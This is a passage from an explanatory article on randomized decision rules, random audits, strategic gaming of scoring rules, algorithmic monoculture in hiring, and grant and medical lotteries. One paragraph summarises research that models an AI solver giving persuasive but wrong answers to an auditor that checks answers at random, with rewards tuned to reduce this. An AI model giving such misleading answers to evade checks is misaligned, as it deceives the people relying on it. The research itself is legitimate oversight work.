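Randomizing also helps when outsiders have to accept the findings. Icard borrows a distinction between experiments to learn and experiments to prove. A researcher who is certain that only one trait could affect the result, and that two of four participants have it, should put one of those two in each group. But a regulator may distrust an assignment the researcher chose by hand, because it could hide a favourable selection. Similarly, if an organisation wants to show that its model rejects the right people, accepting a random sample of those the model would have rejected is better evidence than accepting a few that staff picked.

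### Rules that must work with little memory

The proof treats every random rule as a mixture of fixed rules that the decision-maker could have used. Icard's main argument is that this assumption fails when memory is limited, even for a decision-maker with perfect judgement and unlimited time to plan.

The illustration is a game in which a guesser tries to tell which of two equally likely coins is being tossed. One lands heads 99% of the time and the other 90%. The guesser names a coin after each toss, but can remember only the current guess. The best fixed strategy is to start with the 99% coin and switch for good at the first tail. This works at first, but even the 99% coin eventually lands tails, so accuracy falls to about 68% after 100 tosses, 57% after 200, and hardly better than chance by 500.

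A randomized guesser also switches at a tail, but after each later head it returns to its original guess with a probability of about 3%. This random step gives it an easy way to correct a mistaken guess, and it is right at least 77% of the time for any number of tosses beyond a few dozen. No mixture of fixed strategies with the same memory can match that, because after 500 tosses each of them is right close to 50% of the time, and so is any average of them.

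In another of Icard's examples, a driver will pass 35 stop signs. There is a 10% chance of a police officer at each, a ticket costs 20, and stopping *K* times costs 1.1 to the power *K* because the wear on the car compounds. The best plan is to stop 32 times and skip three signs, which costs about 27.1 on average, but a driver who cannot remember earlier signs cannot carry it out. Always stopping costs about 28.1 and never stopping costs 70. Randomly skipping each sign with 10% probability costs about 27.4, which closes most of the gap between always stopping and the best plan.

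Most organisations keep records, so this argument rarely applies to a whole tax office or bank. It is more relevant to software that handles each case without information about the others. A customs post that can count lorries can search every tenth one, but a set of scanners with no shared count can search about 10% only by picking lorries at random.

### Opponents who see the rule

The proof also assumes that the state of the world does not depend on the rule. In rock-paper-scissors, an opponent who learns your rule before moving will beat any fixed choice every time, while an equal draw among the three moves breaks even on average. Icard regards this as a clear case for randomizing. The dispute is over opponents who can only guess your move. If you think your opponent is even slightly more likely to play rock, the baseline result applies and you should always play paper. Icard accepts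 this, but points out that a footballer taking a penalty has no time to form a reliable forecast, and that a random choice guarantees at least an even chance of sending the ball the opposite way from the goalkeeper.

An organisation that applies one rule to thousands of cases is usually closer to facing an opponent who knows the rule than one who doesn't, because tax advisers and applicants can compare results and work out what the software rewards.

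### The inspection game

The simplest model of this situation is the inspection game. An inspector decides whether to visit a firm, and the firm decides whether to break the rules. Breaking the rules gains the firm 2 if the inspector stays away and costs it a fine of 8 if the inspector comes. Each visit costs the inspector 1, and an undetected violation costs the inspector 10. Each cell gives the inspector's result and then the firm's:

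| | Firm violates | Firm complies |
|---|---|---|
| Inspector visits | −1, −8 | −1, 0 |
| Inspector stays away | −10, +2 | 0, 0 |

No pair of fixed choices is stable. If the inspector always visits, the firm complies. The visits are then a waste, so the inspector stops making them. The firm starts violating, and the inspector resumes the visits.

Now let the inspector visit with probability *p* and the firm violate with probability *q*. The firm gains 2(1 − *p*) − 8*p* = 2 − 10*p* on average by violating and 0 by complying, so it is indifferent when *p* is 20%. The inspector loses 1 by visiting and 10*q* on average by staying away, so it is indifferent when *q* is 10%. Inspection at 20% and violation at 10% is the only pair of probabilities at which neither side gains by changing its behaviour. The inspector's expected loss is then 1.

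Each side's probability depends on the other side's payoffs, so a higher fine reduces inspections but not violations. If the fine rises from 8 to 18, the firm's average gain from violating becomes 2 − 20*p*, so the firm is indifferent at *p* = 10%, half the previous inspection rate. The violation rate stays at 10% because it depends on the inspector's costs, which have not changed. With fewer visits, the share of occasions on which a violation goes undetected rises from 8% to 9%. Reducing violations requires a change on the inspector's side. If a visit cost 0.5, for example, the violation rate would fall to 5%.

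The same structure appears in the training of AI models. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) models a solver, which may give a persuasive but wrong answer, and an auditor, which decides whether to send the answer for a closer check. Its general formula gives 20% and 10% when the training rewards match the payoffs above. The formula also covers a penalty on the auditor for checking a sound answer, which the simple game leaves out. A penalty of 5 raises the solver's violation rate from 10% to 40%, because checking is then worthwhile for the auditor only if violations are more common.

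Agarwal and colleagues add that models whose behaviour changes gradually in training do not reliably settle at the calculated probabilities, so the researchers keep adjusting the rewards during training. With Qwen2.5-7B, a small language model, this cut confidently wrong answers on programming benchmarks by as much as 52%. The result supports changing the rewards over time but provides little evidence about random auditing itself. Field experiments would have to test whether human firms behave as the game predicts.

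### Pledging an inspection rate

The inspector does far better by announcing an inspection rate and being bound to follow it. If the pledged rate is 21%, violating brings the firm 2 − 2.1 = −0.1 on average, so the firm complies. The inspector's only cost is then the visits, which average 0.21, compared with an expected cost of 1 without the pledge.

With a pledge, a higher fine also helps the inspector. If the fine is 18, a rate just above 10% is enough, and the inspector's cost falls to about 0.1. Without the pledge, the same fine left the inspector no better off.

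The pledged rate needs a safety margin. At exactly 20%, the firm loses nothing by violating, and if it always violates, the inspector's expected cost is 0.2 + 0.8 × 10 = 8.2. At 19%, the firm expects to gain by violating. Pledging 25% costs 0.25 and protects against a small mistake about the firm's gains.

A pledge works only if the firm believes it. Once every firm complies, each visit finds nothing, and the inspector can save 0.21 by quietly staying at home. A firm that suspects this has no reason to behave as if the rate were 21%. This is one reason to make draws checkable. If outsiders can confirm that the inspector ran the draw at the pledged rate and visited the firms selected, an inspector who stays at home risks exposure.

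Outsiders must be able to check the draw afterwards, but the firm must not see the result beforehand. In *A benchmark for strategic auditee gaming under continuous compliance monitoring*, Burnat and Davidson (2026) simulate a company that reports a figure between 0 and 1 in each of twelve rounds and an auditor that checks four rounds picked at random. When the company knew the four rounds, it reported honestly in those and overstated the figure by 0.05 in the other eight, so the auditor found no discrepancy. When the auditor kept the draw private, it found the discrepancy. Burnat and Davidson wrote the company's strategy into the simulation, so the result shows that the loophole exists but not how often companies use it.

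### How much a random sample catches

The inspection game concerns a firm deciding whether to break a rule. An auditor may instead face a large set of existing records and want to know how likely a random sample is to include at least one of the *k* bad ones. *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party* (Karamuk, Glinka and Wolff, 2026) gives the formula. If each record enters the sample independently with probability *p*, a particular bad record is missed with probability 1 − *p*. All *k* are missed with probability (1 − *p*)ᵏ, so the chance of catching at least one is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ.

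| Sampling rate | 1 bad record | 10 bad records | 50 bad records |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 10% | 39% |
| 10% | 10% | 65% | 99.5% |
| 20% | 20% | 89% | over 99.9% |

The chance of catching a bad record depends on the share of records sampled and the number that are bad, so a 10% sample is as likely to find a single bad record among a million as among a hundred. For a 95% chance of catching at least one bad record, the auditor must sample 95% of the records if one is bad, about 26% if ten are, and about 6% if fifty are. Random sampling is therefore much better at detecting widespread cheating than a single forged document.

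An auditor may prefer to draw a fixed number of records rather than select each one independently, and the choice matters when bad records are common. If half of 100 records are bad and the auditor draws exactly one, the chance of catching a bad one is 50%. If each record instead has an independent 1% chance of selection, the chance of catching a bad one is only 39.5%, partly because the sample is sometimes empty. Both calculations assume that the auditor recognises a bad record on seeing it and that the organisation cannot secretly repeat the draw until the sample looks clean.

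### Random scoring rules and gaming

People can also respond to a scoring rule by changing the information it uses. A student may retake an admissions test until the score goes up without becoming a better student. Researchers call this problem strategic classification. In the usual model, the decision-maker publishes a rule and the applicants then respond.

Braverman and Garg (2020), in *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification*, begin with a fixed rule that works fairly well even though applicants can raise their scores. Scores run from 1 to 100, and applicants with 50 or more are qualified. Acceptance is worth 1 to an applicant, and each extra point costs a third. Raising the cut-off from 50 to 52 keeps out everyone below 50, because even an applicant at 49 would need three more points, which cost as much as acceptance is worth. Accuracy is perfect, but qualified applicants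 at 50 and 51 now have to raise their scores to 52. Braverman and Garg call this wasted effort the cost of strategy, and they define a rule's efficiency as its accuracy minus that cost.

The decision-maker cannot always raise the cut-off. Suppose half the applicants have a low score and half have a high score, and only the high scorers are qualified. Being accepted is worth 1 to an applicant, and faking a high score costs 0.5. If the rule accepts only high scores, every low scorer fakes one and gets in. Accepting everyone or rejecting everyone is also right half the time, so no fixed rule has an accuracy above 0.5. Now suppose the rule always accepts high scorers and accepts low scorers with a 50% chance. Faking raises a low scorer's chance by 0.5 and costs 0.5, so low scorers have no reason to do it. The rule is right about all the high scorers and half the low scorers, which gives it an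 accuracy of 0.75.

Judging rules by accuracy alone can favor one that makes qualified applicants spend effort to be accepted. In another of their examples there are three scores, and applicants with the middle and top scores are qualified. Low scorers can move to the middle with no effort, and anyone can reach the top with an effort of 0.9. The random rule always accepts the top score, never the middle one, and the low score one time in ten. Qualified applicants in the middle then move to the top, low scorers stay where they are, and accuracy is about 0.97, compared with 0.67 for the best fixed rule. After subtracting the effort of the applicants who moved up from the middle, the random rule's efficiency is 0.67, the same as if the decision-maker accepted everyone.

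Their main theorem is that for any rule, there is another that is at least as efficient and gives nobody a reason to change their score. The new rule sets each applicant's chance of acceptance to the chance their best response to the old rule would bring, minus the effort of that response. Nobody can gain by changing their score, because the new rule already gives them the net benefit of doing so. The chance of acceptance never rises between two scores by more than the effort of getting from one to the other. The result is a lottery in which the chance rises gradually with the score, much like the one Goldberg and colleagues propose for research grants, but here the gradual rise is meant to make gaming pointless. The easier a score is to fake, the more gradual the rise must be and the less accurate the rule. The theorem covers a single score, and it can fail if wasted effort is given less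 weight than accuracy.

The random rule has the same weakness as the inspector's pledge. In the two-score example, nobody fakes a score under the random rule, so the decision-maker could then switch to accepting only high scorers and be right every time. But applicants who expected the switch would fake the high score, and accuracy would fall back to 0.5. Braverman and Garg prove that whenever a random rule is more accurate than every fixed rule, the decision-maker gains by abandoning it after applicants have responded. The temptation is stronger where many colleges or employers choose separately, since each has little effect on how applicants behave across the market.

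They suggest getting round this by making the score itself noisier, for instance by restricting what information the decision-maker may see. In some of their examples, a fixed cut-off on a noisy score is more accurate than any fixed cut-off on an exact one. In others, noise also removes a disadvantage for a minority group that finds faking easier or harder than the majority does. A limit on an institution's information is easier to enforce than a promise to ignore what it already knows.

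### Combining a scoring rule with random audits

A random scoring rule deters gaming by accepting some unqualified people or rejecting some qualified ones. An organisation that can verify what applicants tell it can instead penalise faking. *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (Ebrahimi and Franceschetti, 2026) models a firm that chooses a scoring rule and, for each item applicants could fake, a probability of detecting the fake and a penalty for it.

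In their example, an applicant falls one point short of acceptance. The applicant could close the gap honestly by earning a credential, at a cost of 0.6, or cheat by inflating income, at 0.3, or overstating assets, at 0.2. Getting caught leaves the applicant 2 worse off than being accepted. With a 5% chance of detection, the expected loss adds 0.1 to the cost of each fake, so overstating assets costs 0.3, the least of the three options. With a 40% chance, it costs 1.0, so the applicant earns the credential instead. The switch happens at 20%, where overstating assets costs 0.2 + 0.4 = 0.6, the same as the credential. A feature that looks too easy to fake may therefore be usable if the firm checks it often enough.

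They also compare audits with random acceptance. Suppose applicants can fake a high score cheaply and the firm cannot raise the bar any further. Any random rule that stops the faking still loses at least *q*(1 − *c*) compared with a perfect audit, where *q* is the share of applicants who are qualified and *c* is the cost of faking as a fraction of the value of acceptance. In Braverman and Garg's two-score example, *q* and *c* are both one half, so the minimum loss is 0.25, which equals the gap between their random rule's accuracy of 0.75 and perfect accuracy. Audits do better because they separate honest applicants from fakers, which a random acceptance rule cannot do. Real audits cost money and make mistakes, so the advantage will be smaller in practice.

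Ebrahimi and Franceschetti argue against auditing as much as possible because of those mistakes. Suppose acceptance is worth 1, faking costs 0.2, and getting caught, as before, leaves a faker 2 worse off than acceptance would. An unqualified applicant with no honest route then stops faking once detection reaches 40%. If audits wrongly flag honest applicants at a tenth of the detection rate, they flag 4% of them at 40% detection. Doubling detection to 80% would wrongly flag 8% and deter nobody else. A firm may also do best to audit less and let some people cheat, because people who lose little by getting caught are deterred only by heavy auditing. Some remaining fraud therefore doesn't prove that an audit programme has failed.

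Whether people cheat depends only on the chance of detection multiplied by the penalty, so a 20% chance with a loss of 2 deters as well as a 4% chance with a loss of 10. Frequent checks cost the firm money, while heavy penalties fall hardest on the few honest people whom the audit wrongly flags. A firm that doesn't bear that harm will check rarely and set the heaviest penalty it can, whereas a planner who counts the harm will check more and punish less.

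The best way to assign a limited number of auditors can be hard to compute. If applicants can switch between several fakeable items, checking one of them achieves little until the firm also checks the others. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti prove that finding the best allocation is then NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every large case quickly. The problem is no longer hard if the firm values only deterrence and pays for each unit of checking, with no fixed cap.

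*Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (Das, Yu and Zhang, 2026) studies people who claim benefits, such as applicants to the US Supplemental Security Income programme, who must have less than $2,000 in countable assets. The agency pledges an audit probability for each type of claim, and the paper judges each pledge by the worst stable pattern of behaviour it allows. In the simplest case, half the claimants are entitled to 1 and half to 2, a false claim to 2 brings a penalty of 4, and an audit costs 1. A person entitled to 1 gets 2 − 4*p* on average by lying, where *p* is the audit probability, so the critical audit rate is 25%. Just above that rate, everyone tells the truth and the agency's result is close to 1.875. At exactly 25%, everyone may lie, and the result drops to 0.25. No rate is best, because any rate above 25% could be slightly lower and still be above 25%. The paper therefore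 gives a fast method for finding a rate as close to the ideal as the agency likes.

Two of their other results matter for pledges. First, raising the penalty lets the agency cut audits in proportion without changing anyone's behaviour, which confirms for many types of claim what was already shown for one firm under a pledged inspection rate. Second, an agency that adjusts its audit rates after seeing how many people made each type of claim gains nothing over one that fixes them in advance. The second result assumes a very large number of claimants and penalties that rise no faster, in proportion, than the payments. Where it holds, the agency can publish its rates beforehand without doing worse, and outsiders can check the draws against them.

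These results assume that the agency knows who is tempted and by how much. If it doesn't, it has to learn by auditing, and the problem of unseen outcomes returns, because nobody observes what a deterred cheat would have done. Das and colleagues solve this by having the agency draw an audit policy at random from a list in each round, with higher chances for policies that have worked well so far. The agency's total shortfall against the best single policy in hindsight grows only with the square root of the number of rounds, even if the mix of claimants keeps changing. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti find a similar rate when the gains from cheating are spread smoothly across people. When many people share the same few levels of gain, the shortfall can grow with the two-thirds power of the number of rounds. Leaving constants aside, that is about 10,000 over a million rounds, compared with about 1,000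 in the smooth case.

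## Simulations and hiring records on random selection

Except in the special cases where a random rule beats every fixed one, a draw lowers the average score of the people selected, but it may keep the same people from being rejected everywhere. Researchers have estimated both effects, mostly in simulations, and records from one hiring company show how often the same applicants fail repeatedly.

### The exclusion rate and the cost of lowering it

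The systemic exclusion rate is the share of people whom every decision-maker in a group turns down. Suppose three employers each interview 24 of the same 100 applicants, using the same scores. If each employer picks the top scorers, all three interview the same 24 people, so the exclusion rate is 76%.

Now suppose each employer interviews the top 12 and holds its own equal draw among the next 24 people for the other 12 interviews. Someone in the draw has a 50% chance at each employer and a one in eight chance of missing out at all three. On average, three of the 24 miss out, along with the 64 people who ranked too low to enter, so the exclusion rate falls to 67%. Adding employers could never bring it below 64%. Widening the draw to 48 people lowers the rate further, to about 60% with three employers, but more of the interviews go to weaker applicants.

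Jain and colleagues simulated this trade-off with hypothetical people. Each person has a claim between 0 and 1, which is also the chance that selecting them will benefit the employer. This assumption is the least favourable to a lottery, because every departure from the top scores then reduces the expected benefit. Each employer sees the claims with a small random error and selects a quarter of the people. A weighted lottery over everyone cut exclusion substantially, whether most claims were weak, average or strong.

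A partial lottery reduced the expected benefit much less. When employers gave half the places to the strongest claims and drew the rest among the people closest to the cut-off, the expected benefit fell by less than 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, and by about 2% when most claims were near the average. Jain and colleagues then varied the size of the draw to find the lowest exclusion rate for each level of lost benefit. With more than two employers, a loss of about 2% cut exclusion by more than 20%. Larger draws lost disproportionately more benefit, so the first few random places reduce exclusion the most for the benefit lost.

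### Unemployment records from Switzerland

Jain and colleagues also tested draws on real outcomes, using 2003 records of 78,294 unemployed people in Switzerland who had received no job-search help or training. The task was to pick the quarter most likely to stay out of work for at least a year. About 44% of the group stayed out of work that long, so an equal lottery would be right about as often. Picking the quarter with the highest predicted risk was right 63.3% of the time, averaged over three types of model.

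Filling half the places by random draw among people near the cut-off lowered that figure by only 0.8 percentage points. People just above and just below a cut-off have similar predictions, and the model is wrong about more than a third of the people it picks even without a draw.

The researchers got a better result by retraining a model and drawing lots where the versions disagreed, since they take disagreement as a sign of uncertainty. They trained 11 versions of each model on random halves of the training data. The table compares this method with a draw near the cut-off that randomizes the same number of places. The last three columns give the share of selected people who stayed unemployed for a year.

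| Model | Places drawn | Top scores | Draw where versions disagree | Draw near the cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 14.0% | 63.1% | 62.9% | 62.8% |
| Random forest | 32.2% | 64.3% | 64.1% | 63.7% |
| Decision tree | 73.7% | 62.9% | 61.5% | 58.9% |

With the random forest, which averages many decision trees, the organisation could fill almost a third of its places by lottery and lose 0.2 points. A single decision tree changes so much with its training data that the organisation filled nearly three-quarters of the places by lottery and lost 1.4 points. Part of the method's advantage probably comes from the voting, since 11 models together usually predict better than one.

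Some measures of uncertainty work less well. Jain and colleagues also flagged the fifth of people who least resembled the others in the data. They then filled any places that the top-score rule would have given to this group by a draw in which every member had an equal chance. This randomized only 1% to 3% of the places but lost 0.4 to 0.7 points, because the draw ignored the scores of a fifth of all candidates.

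When the researchers simulated several decision-makers using these data, small losses again brought much larger reductions in exclusion. But these are not hiring records, and success here means that training places reached people who would otherwise have stayed unemployed, which doesn't show that the training would have helped them.

### Repeated rejection at 156 employers

In *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) followed applicants across employers to see whether the same people fail everywhere. They used records from pymetrics, a company that screens job applicants through online games. The records cover about 4.2 million applications by 3.4 million people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. For each employer, pymetrics trains a model to distinguish current staff from random players, and the model then recommends or does not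 recommend each applicant.

On average, the models did not recommend about 42% of applications. Bommasani and colleagues count these as rejections, because positions attracted about 2,400 applications on average and recruiters could not read them all. The researchers do not know whom the employers hired.

Among people who applied to four positions, the models rejected 10% from all four. If each position had independently rejected 42% of its applicants, about 3% would have been rejected from all four. Among people who applied to ten positions, the models rejected 4% from all ten, which was also well above chance. One reason is that pymetrics stores a person's game results and reuses them for any application within the next 330 days. Another is that 42 of the models served more than one company, so a rejection at one of those companies guaranteed a rejection at any other company using the same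 model.

The researchers then asked pymetrics to score a random sample of 939 applicants with 495 models. Every applicant would have passed at least 52 of them. Since nobody applies for 495 jobs, the researchers also limited each person to models that had screened similar applicants. Under that limit, a person needed 25 applications to bring the risk of rejection from every job below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent.

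It is less certain whether this pattern is peculiar to algorithms. Bommasani and colleagues compared it with an earlier experiment that sent 83,000 invented applications to 108 large American companies. In that experiment, applicants were rejected everywhere they applied about as often as independent decisions would predict. But the experiment's designers made the applicants equally appealing. Real applicants differ, and employers that shared no software would still agree about some of the weakest ones.

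No employer in these records held a lottery. The scoring was fixed, so the same game results always led to the same recommendation, which let the researchers rescore people. The study therefore measures a problem that a lottery might reduce, not the effect of a lottery. Independent draws with equal chances would bring the 25 applications down to about 10, but a partial lottery would reduce them less because it leaves clear rejections in place.

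### Different models that make the same mistakes

If employers bought different models, their errors might cancel out without a lottery. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) tested this on more than 350 language models. On one set of multiple-choice questions with three wrong answers each, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had guessed. Models from the same company agreed more, but so did the more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

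The researchers also had 20 models rate 60 CVs against 30 job descriptions. In a simulation where 20 employers each interviewed their top quarter of applicants, random rankings would have left only about 0.3% of applicants without an interview. When the employers used a variety of language models, about 20% got none, though some of them may have been poor candidates. The newest models in the hiring test date from 2024, so the exact figures are old, but the link between accuracy and agreement gives little reason to expect that better models will disagree more.

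An independent draw avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on the models giving different results. But a draw adds no information about the candidates, and using different models sometimes does. Hedden and Raghavan simulated employers hiring from 1,000 candidates. Employers using separate scores with independent errors hired better people than employers sharing one equally accurate score. Averaging all the scores into one shared ranking produced the best hires.

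### Whether fewer people end up without a job

A lower exclusion rate does not mean that more people get jobs. In the example with three employers, the draws spread 72 interviews over 33 people instead of 24. But if each employer has five vacancies, 15 people get hired either way.

Hedden and Raghavan make this their main reply to the worry about systemic exclusion. The argument compares one algorithm shared by all firms with a different algorithm at each firm:

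1. Suppose 100 candidates compete for 90 jobs, and the firms hire one after another.
2. Even if all firms share one ranking, rejection by the first firm does not imply rejection by the next. The first firm's runner-up is now the best candidate left.
3. The firms carry on until they have filled all 90 jobs, so ten people have no job.
4. If each firm uses its own algorithm, the firms still fill 90 jobs, and ten people still have none.

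Different algorithms would give more people a job if every firm hired anyone who scored above a set cut-off, but Hedden and Raghavan argue that this assumes there are more jobs when the algorithms differ. The one exception they allow is that firms may fail to fill some posts if they all pursue the same few candidates.

The same reasoning applies to lotteries, although Hedden and Raghavan do not discuss them at this point. If the number of jobs is fixed, randomizing changes who misses out but not how many people do.

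Who misses out could still matter, especially if a shared algorithm is more likely to shut out a whole social group. Hedden and Raghavan show that it is not necessarily more likely to do so, even though one algorithm is more likely to be biased against a group than all 90 are. A person whom all 90 algorithms rank second can still end up jobless if each algorithm has a different top candidate, so a group can lose out without any algorithm placing it last. If every available algorithm puts some group at the bottom, sharing one guarantees that group's exclusion. If none does, sharing one prevents such exclusion, while using a mixture might not.

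A lottery doesn't necessarily remove group differences. At about 11% of the pymetrics positions, the models recommended Black applicants at less than four-fifths of the rate of the most-recommended group. This gap disappeared when Bommasani and colleagues pooled all positions. A partial lottery based on the models' scores would keep much of the gap at those positions, because the scores decide who enters the draw.

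The fixed-jobs argument is strongest for a single round of hiring. Over several rounds, the same people might lose each time. Hedden and Raghavan show that using different algorithms doesn't prevent this. Suppose one firm ranks three candidates A, B, C and another ranks them C, B, A. Each firm hires one person, so B doesn't get a job. If both firms reverse their rankings the next year, B loses again. A new lottery each year would spread the losses. If an equal draw left out ten of 100 people each year, any one person would have a one in 100 chance of missing out two years running.

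Hedden and Raghavan find another objection to shared algorithms more convincing: everyone stops exploring. In their simulation, 1,000 people took turns choosing between two options with unknown success rates, and each picked whichever had done better so far. They were more likely to miss the better option when everyone shared one record of past results than when separate groups kept their own. A random draw can deliberately produce the evidence that is lost when people stop exploring.

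Screening data show that models reject the same people more often than would happen by chance, and how many applications it takes to get past them. They don't show whether breaking up this pattern would leave fewer people jobless, because that depends on final hires, unfilled vacancies and how long people search. Bommasani and colleagues also have no independent measure of applicants' ability, so they can't say whether the people every model rejected would have done the jobs well.

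Simulated labour markets suggest two further drawbacks of independent decisions. Kim and colleagues matched 60 applicants to 30 firms with one vacancy each. When all the firms used the same model, the applicants who got jobs were more likely to work for a firm they preferred, because the top-ranked applicants received several offers and could choose. Applying widely also helped less. Someone who sent 30 applications was about twice as likely to get a job as someone who sent one, compared with about seven times as likely when each firm ranked applicants at random. Independent draws also favour people who are able to enter many of them.

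### Drawing from ranges of plausible quality

An organisation that decides to hold a partial lottery has to set the chances. The Swiss grant rule gives everyone in the draw the same chance. In 2025, Goldberg and colleagues proposed a method called MERIT that calculates the chances from ranges of plausible quality. It works as follows:

1. Give each candidate a range from the lowest to the highest plausible quality. For instance, the range could run from the lowest to the highest reviewer's score.
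2. Consider every ranking that fits the ranges. If two ranges overlap, either candidate may be better. If one range lies wholly above another, the order is certain.
3. For any proposed set of chances, find the ranking under which the draw would pick the fewest of the truly best candidates.
4. Choose the chances that make this worst result as good as possible.
5. Adjust them so that a clearly weaker candidate never wins while a clearly stronger one loses.

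For the four course applicants, with ranges of 0.05 either way, any of the top three could be the best. Always choosing the leader might never pick the best applicant. Giving each of the three a one-third chance picks the best applicant one time in three, whichever of them that is.

Goldberg and colleagues prove that a funder who trusts a full probability model of the reviews doesn't need to randomize, because the averaging argument then applies and some fixed rule does at least as well. The case for MERIT therefore depends on the funder being unwilling to say how likely each ranking is. They argue that this unwillingness is often reasonable, because funders rarely learn the true quality of proposals and simple models of reviewers' errors have worked badly in practice.

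Researchers tested MERIT on 353 Swiss grant proposals, 4,035 papers from the machine-learning conference NeurIPS and 11,520 from a similar conference, ICLR. It ran in under five minutes on a laptop. In simulated reviews where some reviewers were stricter than others, MERIT, the Swiss rule and a fixed rule that corrected for strictness all found about the same share of the best proposals. Judged by the worst ranking that fitted the ranges, MERIT did better than the Swiss rule by up to 19 percentage points. MERIT optimizes that measure, so the size of the gap is more informative than its direction.

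The choice of ranges mattered at least as much as the choice of method. MERIT put 3.4% of the grant proposals into the draw when it used the Swiss funder's own ranges. It put 26.9% of the same proposals into the draw when the researchers built the ranges by replacing each missing review with the lowest and highest possible scores.

MERIT and the Swiss rule have an odd flaw in that a bigger budget can lower a candidate's chance of selection. Suppose proposals 1 and 2 have overlapping ranges, proposals 2, 3 and 4 all overlap one another, and proposal 1 is clearly better than 3 and 4. With one grant, proposals 1 and 2 each have a 50% chance. With two grants, proposal 1 is certain to be among the best two, so it gets a grant without a draw. The other three have equal chances at the second grant, so proposal 2's chance falls to one in three. In the real Swiss data, increasing the number of grants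 from 89 to 90 cut some proposals' chances from 75% to 52% under the Swiss rule. Goldberg and colleagues prove that no method can always avoid this flaw and also have the best worst-case result. Their modified version of MERIT avoids it but has a weaker worst-case guarantee.

MERIT sets each candidate's chance of selection, and a separate procedure makes the draw. The procedure lays the candidates' chances end to end along a line, picks a random starting point between 0 and 1, and selects the candidates at that point and at every interval of 1 after it. It is easy to document because it needs only one random number. Each candidate has the chance MERIT set, but some pairs can never be selected together, and which pairs these are depends on the order of the list.

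### Keeping small score changes from causing large jumps

In 2026, Goldberg and colleagues found that both MERIT and the Swiss rule could be very sensitive to a single review. In the NeurIPS and ICLR data, changing one reviewer's score by one point could move a paper's chance of selection by more than 30 percentage points. The lottery is meant to reduce the influence of small score differences, but a paper's chance can still depend on them near the edge of the draw.

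Their alternative, the straight-line rule, is called the Clipped Linear Lottery. It calculates each person's chance of selection by multiplying their score by a slope and adding a shift. The shift is the same for everyone and is set so that the chances add up to the number of places. With a slope of 2 and a shift of −0.6, a score of 0.4 gives a chance of 0.2. A steeper slope brings the rule closer to picking the top scores, and a flatter one closer to an equal lottery.

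The slope also limits the effect of any one review. If each score is the average of four reviews and one review rises by 0.1, the average rises by 0.025. At a slope of 2, that adds at most 0.05 to the candidate's chance. The other candidates together lose the same amount, so the sizes of all the changes add up to at most 0.1.

Goldberg and colleagues also show that this stability lowers the score per place by an average of at most (1 − *s*) ÷ (4 × slope), where *s* is the share of candidates selected. For the course applicants, with one place among four and a slope of 5, the bound is 0.0375, and the actual loss was about 0.016. Unless the slope is very flat, no equally stable rule can improve much on this bound when places are scarce. If the organisation selects one candidate in ten, the possible improvement is at most a tenth.

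In tests on the grant and conference reviews, the Clipped Linear Lottery was much more stable than MERIT and the Swiss rule for the same loss in average score. It also lost less than softmax sampling, a common alternative, at every level of stability. Softmax gives even the weakest candidates some chance, while the Clipped Linear Lottery limits the draw to the middle of the ranking. Under the Clipped Linear Lottery, a larger budget never lowers anyone's chance.

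An organisation cannot always ensure that small changes have only a small effect on a candidate's chance of selection while also keeping MERIT's guarantee that a clearly stronger candidate never loses to a clearly weaker one. If the candidates' ranges are so narrow that none overlap, the organisation must pick the top scores to keep the guarantee, and a tiny change can then move someone from certain success to certain failure. The organisation has to widen the ranges or accept some larger jumps in candidates' chances.

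The methods also suit different kinds of score. MERIT uses only the order of the ranges, so it works for reviewers' marks whose scale means little. The Clipped Linear Lottery treats equal differences in score as equally important, an assumption that is easier to defend for a model's estimated probabilities. Retraining such a model several times could supply the ranges that MERIT needs. But Goldberg and colleagues tested both methods on human reviews, and have not yet studied whether smoother lotteries would reduce the time panels spend on close cases or make the results seem more legitimate to applicants.

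## Lotteries in use for visas, medicines, study places and grants

Simulations usually assume that winners accept the prize and that holding a draw doesn't change who enters. Hospitals, governments and research funders can't rely on either assumption when they run real lotteries, and their records show how applicants behave. That behaviour should carry over to AI-driven decisions because applicants respond to the odds regardless of who or what calculated them. Most of these lotteries used no AI and based the chances on a neighbourhood index, a wage survey, school marks or reviewers' scores.

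### Antibody doses in Pennsylvania

In December 2021 UPMC, a health system with 35 hospitals, learned that it would receive 450 doses of an antibody drug that helps protect people with weak immune systems from COVID-19. More than 200,000 of its patients might have qualified. *Weighted Lottery to Equitably Allocate Scarce Supply of COVID-19 Monoclonal Antibody* (McCreary, Essien and colleagues, 2023) describes how a committee of clinicians and community representatives designed a draw in two weeks. The committee decided against offering the drug first come, first served or by doctors' referral, because neither method would give every patient a real chance and both would probably widen existing health gaps.

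The committee limited the first draw to the 10,834 people with the most severe immune problems. Staff found them by searching medical records, so nobody had to apply. Each person got one entry, except the 1,800 who lived in disadvantaged neighbourhoods, who got two, partly because they faced a higher risk of infection. Staff identified these neighbourhoods with the Area Deprivation Index, a score from 1 to 100 that combines 17 measures of education, employment, housing and poverty. State guidelines did not allow hospitals to consider race directly, but the extra entry favoured Black patients, because 44.6% of Black patients lived in such neighbourhoods, compared with 14.5% of White patients.

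People from disadvantaged neighbourhoods won 29.1% of the doses, compared with an average of 16.6% in 10,000 simulated equal lotteries. Black patients won 9.1%, compared with 7.1%. Both increases follow from the design. If 1,800 of 10,834 people have two entries each, they hold about 28% of all entries and should win about 28% of the doses. The result shows that the hospital could run the draw as planned, but anyone could have calculated the effect on the winners beforehand.

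Take-up was much harder to predict. Only 125 of the 450 winners received the drug. Another 181 declined it, 86 never answered the phone, and 46 were no longer eligible when staff reached them, for example because they had caught COVID-19. Winners from disadvantaged neighbourhoods received the drug about as often as other winners, but only 3 of the 41 Black winners did, compared with 118 of the 402 White winners. Black patients made up 7.1% of the people in the draw, 9.1% of the winners and 2.4% of the people treated.

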